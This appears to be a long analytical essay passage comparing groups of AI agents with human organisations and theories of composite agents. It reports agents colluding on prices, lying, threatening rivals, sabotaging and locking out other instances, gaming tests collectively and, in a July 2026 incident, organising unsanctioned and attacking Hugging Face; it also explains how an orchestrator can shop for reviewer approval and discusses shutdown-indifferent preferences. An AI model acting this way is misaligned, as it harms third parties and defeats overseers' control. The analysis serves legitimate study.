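Some approvals in current products involve no review. Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, in which several longer-running instances work as a team, share a task list and message each other directly. A teammate that starts in planning mode has to send its plan to the lead instance for approval, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The lead is therefore not a veto player here, although it looks like one in the message log. A teammate can reject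 the lead's request to shut down, though the user can still stop it. Users can also add a script that prevents a task from being marked complete, so a system can contain a veto that no agent holds.

Even a real veto may be easy to bypass if the orchestrator can choose the reviewer. Suppose each reviewer catches a certain mistake 90 per cent of the time, and the orchestrator can ask up to ten reviewers, stopping when one approves. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten catch the mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the mistake gets through about 65 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the program has to treat the first rejection as final until someone changes the work.

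A reviewer that runs on the same weights as the writer may have the same blind spots. If it does, it will approve the resulting mistakes however often the orchestrator asks. Its veto then resembles that of an absorbed player, which blocks nothing that others would have accepted. Using a different model as the reviewer, or giving it different evidence, could make the review more independent.

A long-lived agent with memory and a budget comes much closer to a human member. Claude Code can give a subagent a folder that lasts from one conversation to the next, and it loads the first part of the subagent's notes into each new run. It doesn't give the subagent its own budget, because all of a session's subagents share the main conversation's usage limits, but a company could add one. For example, an agent that buys advertising for a shop might have 1,000 euros a month, be allowed to carry over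 what it doesn't spend, and have instructions to maximise sales over the year.

This agent has a reason to save 200 euros in October if advertising sells more in December. It might lend the money to the agent that runs the shop's email campaigns in return for a larger sum in December, and record the deal in its notes. It could also refuse, because the email agent can't spend the money without its consent. The advertising agent has a stake in the future because its instructions cover the whole year and its unspent budget carries over from month to month. Memory alone wouldn't give it that stake, since a helper can learn from notes on earlier runs even if nothing it is trying to achieve depends on the next one.

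A prompted agent that lasts across many runs is more like an office than the person who holds it. When one run ends, the next takes over its notes, account and instructions, and an operator could also replace the underlying model. The agent's agreements are fragile because anyone who can edit the notes can delete a promise, and the next run may have no other record of it, whereas a new finance minister can ask the old one what was promised.

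Agents that serve different owners are also close to human members of a coalition, even if they run only briefly. In the used-car example, suppose the buyer will pay up to 9,000 euros and the seller will accept anything above 7,000. Each agent has access to its own owner's limit and has a reason to hide it. If they agree on 8,000, both owners gain 1,000, and mutual gains like this hold a coalition together. If the seller's agent insists on 9,500, the buyer's agent can refuse the deal, and the buyer keeps the money. Most of these conditions hold because the owners have the money, the car and the right to sign a contract.

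While they negotiate, the agents may also learn things their owners don't know, which gives each owner a delegation problem as well. The buyer has to trust that the agent pushed for a low price, and can't easily tell how hard the agent tried.

Agents that negotiate for a buyer and a seller are less independent than they appear if they run on the same model. Suppose the model tends to settle halfway between the two opening offers. A seller who knows this can get a higher price by having the agent open high. If it opens at 11,000 and the buyer's agent opens at 6,000, they will settle at 8,500. Other sellers can do the same to every buyer whose agent runs on that model. Two opposing parties who hire lawyers from the same firm have a similar problem, but the lawyers can recognise the conflict of interest and decline one of the clients.

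Zhang reports that Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, came with a research preview of "Claw Groups", in which agents from different companies work together. Epoch AI was much less certain that its forecast would hold for agents from different developers with competing interests. Training such agents together would be harder than training Kimi's orchestrator, because their owners would first have to agree on what to reward.

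## Do groups of model instances behave like human organisations?

Several writers think groups of model instances behave like human organisations, at least when things go wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that groups of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, and may do so more often because language models and people think differently. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying how firms grow to decide how large a group of agents should be.

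A group of model instances can resemble a human organisation simply because both have to coordinate their parts. A human team slows down as it grows, partly because its members have to keep each other informed. A program that runs on many processors slows down for much the same reason, even though no processor has an aim of its own. An experiment therefore supports the comparison with institutions only if its result depends on something that members of institutions have and processors lack, such as aims of their own.

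### Unclear instructions and missed checks

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. They studied 150 of the records closely and identified 14 ways such teams fail. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. Flaws in system design, such as an ambiguous task or role, accounted for 44.2 per cent of the failures, problems between agents for 32.3 per cent, and poor checking of results for 23.5 per cent.

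Office workers will recognise these problems, and Cemri and colleagues draw on organisation theory. But an ambiguous instruction can also mislead an instance working alone, and the study doesn't compare the models with human teams. It tested models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its failure rates are out of date.

The list also leaves out many kinds of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gathered problems that programmers had reported on GitHub and found that 63 per cent belonged to types missing from the list's 14. The older list does make finer distinctions about coordination between agents, so its percentages are a better guide to how teams fail at working together than to everything that goes wrong in them.

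### Five ways to organise the same work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single instance with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, and the other agents communicate only with it. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

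The researchers tried all five arrangements on six tests with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Each team had roughly the same computing budget as the single instance, so sending messages left less of it for the task.

| Test | Score of a single instance | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
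| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3 per cent, but this average hides differences between tasks. In the financial test, one agent could read company filings while another read news about regulation. In the Minecraft test, a single instance looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved six blocks into place and made the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, though only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

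The study's error amplification figures are weaker evidence for centralised teams than they seem. It reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single instance. Error amplification also had no statistically significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

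They also built a statistical model that correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations not used to fit it. It predicted scores much less accurately, explaining 37.3 per cent of the variation. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination added little.

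These results support the managerial advice to divide work only where it divides naturally. They don't show that the agents resemble employees, because the same advice applies to processors.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises quickly. Eight people form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. We would expect each agent to use fewer tokens as more agents share a job. The rise beyond eight fits Brooks's argument, although he was writing about delay rather than token use.

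Giving agents job titles may not help much. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups received a general instruction to form teams, some received a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned work to the rest. The games were bad in all three cases.

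The choice of model mattered much more. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mostly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Advice about human organisations concentrates on structure because a manager can't usually replace every employee quickly with a more cooperative one, but with agents, changing the model may be the better remedy.

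### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers check a program, and each misses 10 per cent of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If they always miss the same faults, the chance is 100 in 1,000, and the second and third reviewers find nothing that the first missed.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

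n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

In the reviewer example, a correlation of 0.21 can greatly increase the number of faults that all three reviewers miss. One simple way to produce this correlation is for the reviewers to act as one on 21 per cent of faults and independently on the rest. They then jointly miss 0.21 × 10 per cent plus 0.79 × 0.1 per cent, or about 2.2 per cent. That is 22 times as many faults as independent reviewers would miss, though still far fewer than the 10 per cent that one reviewer would miss alone.

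*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger collection of models. It uses data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models' answers to 12,032. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

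Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more of the same errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to assemble a panel of reviewers that are both accurate and independent. When one model marked another's answers, it gave too much credit to weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

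However, random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and students taking the same test would also pick those more often than chance predicts. To show that models are less independent than people, researchers need to measure people too. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did this for creative tasks and found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

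Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated judge, and found that the two tended to make the same mistakes. The results do not show whether the two shared habits from training or the human markers had followed unwritten conventions, in which case the judges' apparent errors would be partly due to the markers.

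### When copies make the same choice

All of these studies compare different models. Copies of one model should be even more alike, and Anthropic's experiments offer some direct evidence. In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject matter, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

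In these cases the copies made the same choices, but Anthropic doesn't report how often copies overlook the same fault. It expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different contexts and often different models, though a company that starts three reviewers from one prompt recreates the laboratory conditions.

Similar agents can also waste a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

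This looks like the problem of coalition partners who each spend on their own supporters and share the bill. An agent that asks more often may gain a place, but the congestion affects everyone. However, the experiment doesn't show that any agent weighed its gain against the harm to the others. Every copy may simply have used the same programming trick, which would have been harmless if only one had used it. The agents also didn't seem to want capacity for its own sake, since they had jobs to finish.

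### Sellers who stop competing

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a market where every seller paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. In the simplest economic model of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Human sellers who meet repeatedly can earn more by keeping prices high, as long as each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

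When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

The explicit agreements are good evidence that instances can form something like a cartel. The instances had separate aims, and one noted in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. The matching prices among sellers with no communication channel are harder to interpret, because copies with the same costs and information might choose the same price without coordinating. Giving the sellers different models or different costs would help separate the two explanations.

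In another game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which cut their rewards. Their similarity apparently hurt them, although it had helped the sellers. This result would be hard to explain with a theory in which instances cooperate whenever doing so raises their rewards.

Training also affects how model instances compete. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated vending business in which Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Human cartels, by contrast, usually end because someone cheats or the authorities find out.

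### The fact that only one member knows

Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two good things about Alice, and each knows a different good thing about Beth. Each person knows more in favour of Alice, but together they know four good things about Beth and only two about Alice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often make the wrong choice because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

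Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind, about hiring, investment and buying property, and ran 400 for each model. The agents held a discussion and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, while groups running Mythos 5 did so in about 85 per cent.

This is the clearest case of instances reproducing a human finding. The effect depends on private information, which the agents actually had, and the comparison with a single agent shows that the problem came from working as a group. It doesn't require different aims, since all four agents had the same aim of choosing the best candidate. The Mythos 5 result suggests that the weakness may shrink as models improve, so the advice given to managers to draw out the quiet member could go from vital to nearly redundant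 between one model and its successor.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites similar evidence about dissent from a study of debates between agents, in which pressure to agree could suppress a minority that was right.

### Three sets of orders

Most of the groups described so far shared a task. To see what happens when tasks conflict, Anthropic gave three instances of the same model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the program there in a different programming language. At first, none of the instances had information about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

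All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. Some instances locked the rest out of the machine, and others gave up. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three accepted, although the models often locked the others out first.

The experiment confirms that instances with identical weights can still conflict, because the prompts alone gave these instances incompatible aims. The instances also reached agreements. In several Mythos 5 runs, they arranged a contest to see which language made the program run best. The Rust instance looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the losers accepted the result.

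This resembles coalition politics, including the argument over the rules. But a party that joins a coalition normally gets something for its supporters, while the losing instances abandoned their users' instructions only to end the conflict. A lawyer who settled a case on those terms without asking the client would be in trouble. The instances were able to reach an agreement, but it isn't clear that they had the authority to accept these terms.

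### A bank asks for advice

An organisation can also pursue something that its members would reject if asked individually. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared groups of agents with single agents on ten consultancy tasks and two software tasks. In each task, making money or winning an audience conflicted with an ethical goal. Groups scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics in all twelve.

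In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single instance of Opus 4.1 rejected targeting the most profitable customers as predatory and suggested a programme to improve customers' finances. A group of Opus 4.1 instances proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single instance scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the group scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

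Two things seem to have gone wrong. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, concentrated on it and didn't consider the whole proposal. Some agents did raise ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

The researchers based the consultancy tasks on real cases in which American regulators had acted against companies, and the group divided responsibility much as a human organisation does. This doesn't establish that the group had a goal of its own, because an agent that sees only a spreadsheet may give a different answer from one that sees the loan. Giving a single agent the same fragments, one at a time and without the overall request, would show how much of the gap comes from splitting the task.

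The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 and with models from other companies, which scored lower on ethics to begin with. Whether the group was flat or hierarchical made little difference. This is more consistent with the fantasy-game experiment than with Kim, Gu and colleagues' results, in which structure mattered a great deal. But the studies measured different things, and a team's structure can affect whether it finishes a task without affecting which proposal it is willing to make.

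### What happened in July 2026

The largest group of instances that outsiders have studied organised itself without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

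The agents developed a recognisable division of labour. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and agents developed conventions on the board such as HOLD, VETO, "owner" and STOP.

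The agents could be seen as a coalition, like political parties with different supporters that agree on one policy because it helps all of them. Each agent had its own task to pass and could expect to gain from what the others discovered. Many had received impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in finding a way to get a passing score anyway.

But the agents' aims differed very little. They pursued the same kind of result on different tasks, and one agent's success didn't come at another's expense. Most of them were also runs of one model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

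Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for what they called the collective. A coalition partner would normally want something in return for such a sacrifice. But some of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose, which makes their behaviour weaker evidence of loyalty.

Anderson reports another explanation from OpenAI, which believes that training models to work as subagents made them more likely to defer to other agents. An employee follows a manager's instructions partly because the manager can withhold pay or promotion. PHASEONE[big] may not have needed such power if the agents it wrote to already tended to accept assignments.

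We can't tell from the numbers how free the agents were to refuse. Many of the 500 that used the board but didn't join the attack had probably stopped running before it reached its height, so they may not have been dissenters. At least one agent did decide to stay out. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never used the board, so running the same model was not enough to make an agent join.

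On this evidence, the group was more like many copies with the same disposition in the same situation than a coalition of parties with different aims. It was still well organised. Human organisations need contracts, salaries or shared beliefs to get hundreds of people to work on one problem, while these agents seem to have coordinated with a message board and similar tasks.

### Which human findings carry over

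| Finding about people | What groups of instances did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Groups neglect facts that only one member knows | Most models chose badly, but Mythos 5 usually chose well | Reproduced, though it depends on the model |
| Repeated contact helps sellers keep prices up | Sellers agreed on minimum prices | Reproduced, with similarity as a possible cause when they couldn't talk |
| Users of a shared resource overload it | Agents flooded a job queue | Reproduced in outcome, but the reason is uncertain |
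| Dividing responsibility can make a group act worse than its members would | Groups gave less ethical advice than single agents | Reproduced for some models |
| Several reviewers catch far more than one | Different models shared many errors | Holds only partly, and probably less for copies |
| Assigning roles or a leader improves the work | It made little difference to the fantasy games | Not reproduced in that experiment |
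| Vetoes block change, bureaus get too much money, and coalitions overspend | None of these experiments measured it | Open |

Of the findings about institutions, those in the last row depend most on members having their own aims. Anthropic's experiment with three languages comes closest to testing the first of these, since each instance could undo the others' work. However, the experiment did not vary how much the instances' aims differed or give any instance a formal veto.

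A direct test would be easy to run. Three instances could play the parties in the holiday example, with a scaffold that changes a shared setting only if all three agree. Veto theory predicts deadlock, though Mythos 5 might well end it by offering a concession on another setting.

Testing Niskanen's theory requires a different set-up, in which an instance requests tokens from an orchestrator and only the instance can determine how many the job requires. Researchers could compare its requests when it may keep unused tokens for later work with its requests when it loses them. If the requests were equally inflated in both cases, the more likely cause would be a general tendency to request too many tokens, and the remedy would be a better prompt rather than stricter budget review.

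## Can one theory of composite agents cover all three kinds?

Shards, experts and instances met different numbers of the six conditions, but one theory might still cover all three. Game theory covers card players, companies and nuclear powers, and nobody calls the word "player" ambiguous because of that. Some researchers hope for a similar theory of composite agents that would apply equally to the drives in a mind, the departments of a company and the parts of an AI system. If they are right, "subagent" has the same meaning for shards, experts and instances.

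### Agents made of agents

In a conversation with Claude in *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit explains the hope for a single theory. He says that agents composed of other agents are everywhere, but people understand them only piecemeal. He compares this to the time before game theory, when ideas about conflict were scattered across military strategy, gambling and ethics, and few people expected mathematics to unite them.

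He wants a theory to describe the whole and its parts with the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and so can't join a larger group. He also wants the theory to represent goals and beliefs at every level, and conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense.

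To decide whether a group is an agent, Kulveit asks whether treating it as having beliefs and desires helps predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A corporation usually passes the test, while a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't. Even a group with little power, such as a university's Tea Appreciation Society, could pass. The test doesn't depend on what the parts are made of, so it could cover both people and neural networks. Kulveit suggests that training might produce an AI composed of "smaller AIs", one concerned with helpfulness and another with harmlessness.

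Ngo has a similar aim, but in a comment on Kulveit's post he objects to the word "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers that do three different things would be hierarchical without being scale-free. He prefers "coalitional" because coalitions typically divide into smaller coalitions, as a political alliance divides into countries and then provinces.

Ngo expects conflict inside agents because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal. Any goal that can learn from experience will therefore learn to avoid or win such conflicts. He also rejects the standard account of how agents combine, in which the group maximises a weighted average of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. Under this account, whoever has more weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the group doesn't care who gets the cake, and no choice of weights makes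 it prefer a fair division. Ngo thinks Alice and Bob would do better to agree on a procedure in which neither gains by cheating, such as letting one cut and the other choose. He suggests that, inside a single mind, prediction markets could combine beliefs, auctions could select plans and votes could settle values.

This is a good argument for looking for common patterns, but it doesn't yet show that the three kinds of subagent share one. Kulveit says he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a group a real agent, and that the mathematics he wants is missing. Ngo accepts that dividing agents into subagents eventually produces parts that can handle only simple domains. Pope and Turner compared most shards to thermostats, so shards may already be at that level, and an expert that closes brackets almost certainly is.

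A group of agents also isn't always an agent in the same sense as its members. A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* showed this with two players who each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. A player may have a good reason to toss the coin, for instance if she thinks her opponent can anticipate any fixed choice. But if both players toss, the four possible results are equally likely. No set of goals could make this the pair's uniquely best choice, because the average value of the four results can't be higher than the value of the best one.

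Another critic of scale-free theories argues that scale matters because selection acts at particular scales. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because they survive or die together. By this reasoning, experts trained to reduce one shared loss should resemble ants more than political parties.

### Two members and four pizzas

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a more precise reason to describe many systems as groups of agents. Theorists often describe an agent by a utility function, partly because an agent with circular preferences wastes resources. If it would pay a penny to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, it could end up with A again, three pennies poorer. Wentworth pointed out that an agent without a utility function can avoid this by refusing to trade some pairs of options in either direction.

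His example is an agent that likes pepperoni and mushrooms. It prefers either topping to plain cheese and both toppings to one. If it has only one topping, it won't swap it for the other. The agent isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent with a mushroom pizza would accept a pepperoni pizza that came with a free drink, and this one may refuse even then.

A committee of two members, each interested in one topping, would make the same choices:

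| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a change only if it lowers neither member's utility. It will swap plain cheese for pepperoni, because one utility rises and the other stays at 0. It will also swap either single topping for both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the pepperoni member's utility would fall from 1 to 0.

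Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension. In this example it is two, because a single utility function would have to rank pepperoni above mushroom, below it or equal to it. With three toppings and the same preference for more, the order dimension is three. It is finite whenever the number of options is finite.

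The same method works for choices that depend on history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as two separate states. The traveller can never trade one for the other, so her preferences have a gap between them. Wentworth was mainly interested in financial markets, where the hidden history is the distribution of wealth among the traders, and the committee members are real people and firms.

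### Why choices don't reveal the parts

Suppose a system can swap between ten pizzas, each with a different topping, but always keeps the one it has. Ten members who each wanted a different topping would produce this behaviour. So would two members who ranked the toppings in opposite orders, because any swap would displease one of them. A program with no members and the single rule "refuse every swap" would also behave this way. The order dimension is two in all three cases.

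Readers of Wentworth's work disagreed about how much it claimed. One commenter pointed out that gaps in preferences could come from missing information or limited computing power, without any subagents. Others took the committee to describe an agent's behaviour, not its mechanism. One accepted that a committee can model any agent with such gaps, but denied that whatever is true of the committee must also be true of the agent.

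That objection seems right to me about choices, but Wentworth also has an argument about mechanisms. If a system consists of members with utility functions, evolution can alter one member and the whole will still avoid trading in circles. A small change to a differently built system would probably make it waste resources. He therefore conjectures that committee-like behaviour rarely evolves without committee-like parts, and suggests testing this in trained neural networks and bacteria. In the maze-solving network, researchers found machinery that tracked the cheese but nothing they could identify as a second party.

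Wentworth agreed with another commenter that his argument depends mostly on the rule of unanimous consent, not on the members. That rule requires a status quo. A language model has none when it picks its next token, but it may have one when it decides whether to edit a file. Its decisions about edits could show gaps in its preferences like a committee's, but an experimenter would still have to look inside the model to find what caused them.

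### A contract between John and David

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that its members would gain by signing a contract, which would turn the committee into a single utility maximiser. Their example uses themselves and five pizzas:

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
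| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Their vetoes stop them from trading mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, even though both would be better off with the pepperoni.

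Suppose they are offered a swap from mushroom to anchovy on 30 of a hundred evenings, and from anchovy to pepperoni on 60 others. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain 90 points. David's total would not change, because he would gain 60 points from the swaps to anchovy and lose 60 from the swaps to pepperoni.

They can solve this by tossing a coin when they sign. John gives up his veto on anchovy however the coin lands, and David gives up his veto on pepperoni only if it lands heads. On average, 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and each man expects to gain 30 points. After heads, they choose as if they ranked sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. After tails, pepperoni and anchovy tie for second place. Either way, one utility function now describes all their choices.

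Wentworth and Lorell claim that members can gain from such a contract whenever the committee prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. The four pizzas from 2019 contain no such set of three until someone adds the free drink. Once no such set remains, the committee acts as a single utility maximiser, except that it refuses to trade between options that tie. The contract is a trade across issues, which Tsebelis leaves out of veto theory.

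Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses themselves. The members trade short-sightedly, comparing only the pizza they have with the one on offer, yet they sign the contract for the sake of later trades. Members who looked ahead in both cases would avoid this inconsistency. The planning could instead come from a designer, evolution or a training process.

The members also have to expect the same offers. Suppose David expected 300 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and John expected 60. David would want to give up his veto with a probability below 20 per cent, and John would insist on more than 25 per cent. No probability would satisfy both, although they might add a bet on which of them was right.

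### An agent that keeps its gaps

The argument affects Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown. If a system has no preference between shutting down now and continuing, it should have no reason to use resources to prevent or cause shutdown. But if systems tend to develop preferences where they had none, such a system might come to prefer staying on.

Thornley replied that the losses come from a short-sighted veto rule, which isn't the only way to choose when preferences are incomplete. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, worked out a different rule, in which the agent looks ahead to where each plan would leave it. Among the plans it finds acceptable now, it picks one that was never strictly worse than any of the others.

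Suppose such an agent has a pepperoni pizza and a free drink, and can't rank mushroom against pepperoni with or without the drink. A careless agent might swap for mushroom, then swap the mushroom for pepperoni without a drink. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost the drink. Petersen's agent may also take the mushroom, but it will then refuse the second swap because it could have kept the pepperoni and the drink. An agent with John and David's combined preferences could use the same rule to avoid their loss. If it knew it could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it would reject any plan that left it with mushroom, because both men prefer pepperoni.

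Petersen proved that this rule prevents such losses in a wide range of situations, including uncertain ones. He also asked whether following it would gradually force the agent to behave as if it had a complete ranking. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will choose, but it was free to pick either at the start. When options appear that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices may settle some comparisons. The number of options it can't rank against each other limits this effect, so some gaps always remain.

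One critic objected that choosing a whole plan at the start might just fill the gaps earlier. Petersen has asked for an example in which the agent itself, rather than the negotiating subagents, strictly prefers to make the commitment. His proofs are a good answer to the claim that an agent with gaps must waste resources. But John and David may still have reason to sign a contract, because two people with separate interests can gain from one even if a well-designed single agent has no use for it. The contract argument therefore predicts what a group will do only if the group has real members, which we can't establish from its choices alone.

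The wider question is still open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further than Thornley by arguing that safety requires incomplete preferences. In its model of the shutdown problem, each action comes with an instruction to shut down or not, and preferences about the task must not depend on preferences about shutdown.

### Which subagents could sign?

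An expert couldn't sign John and David's contract, because it has no veto to give up.

Shards have no vetoes either, and none of the experiments found agreements between them. Training could still have the effect of a contract without any such agreement. If a network kept losing reward because it refused both steps from mushroom to pepperoni, training would tend to strengthen whatever made it accept them. The network might end up with a complete ranking whether or not it had started with separate parts.

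Two instances could make such a contract if they last long enough. Suppose a scaffold lets one instance block changes that slow a program down and another block changes that make it less secure. Each could let through some changes it would otherwise block if the other did the same. They would need a record of the deal and some reason to keep it when it became inconvenient. The instances that Anthropic told to rewrite one program in three languages reached agreements under worse conditions.

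Such a deal would make the two reviewers' decisions look more like those of a single agent, but the reviewers would still have separate contexts and might interpret the deal differently. The user might also be unhappy with the deal, because they set up two reviewers to get two separate checks. A short-lived helper normally couldn't make such a deal, because it has no veto to trade.

### Agents as probabilities

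*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) offers a theory that meets Kulveit's first requirement. The theory treats the whole and each of its parts as probability distributions, or lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

The idea comes partly from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to make them come true. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives a high probability to seeing itself stroke one. Lee and colleagues define an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because training a language model raises the log-probability it gives to the text in its training data.

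Several agents combine into one by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that agent i assigns to outcome o, and βᵢ is the agent's weight. The weights add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the final probabilities add up to 1 too. With two agents of equal weight, the formula multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results.

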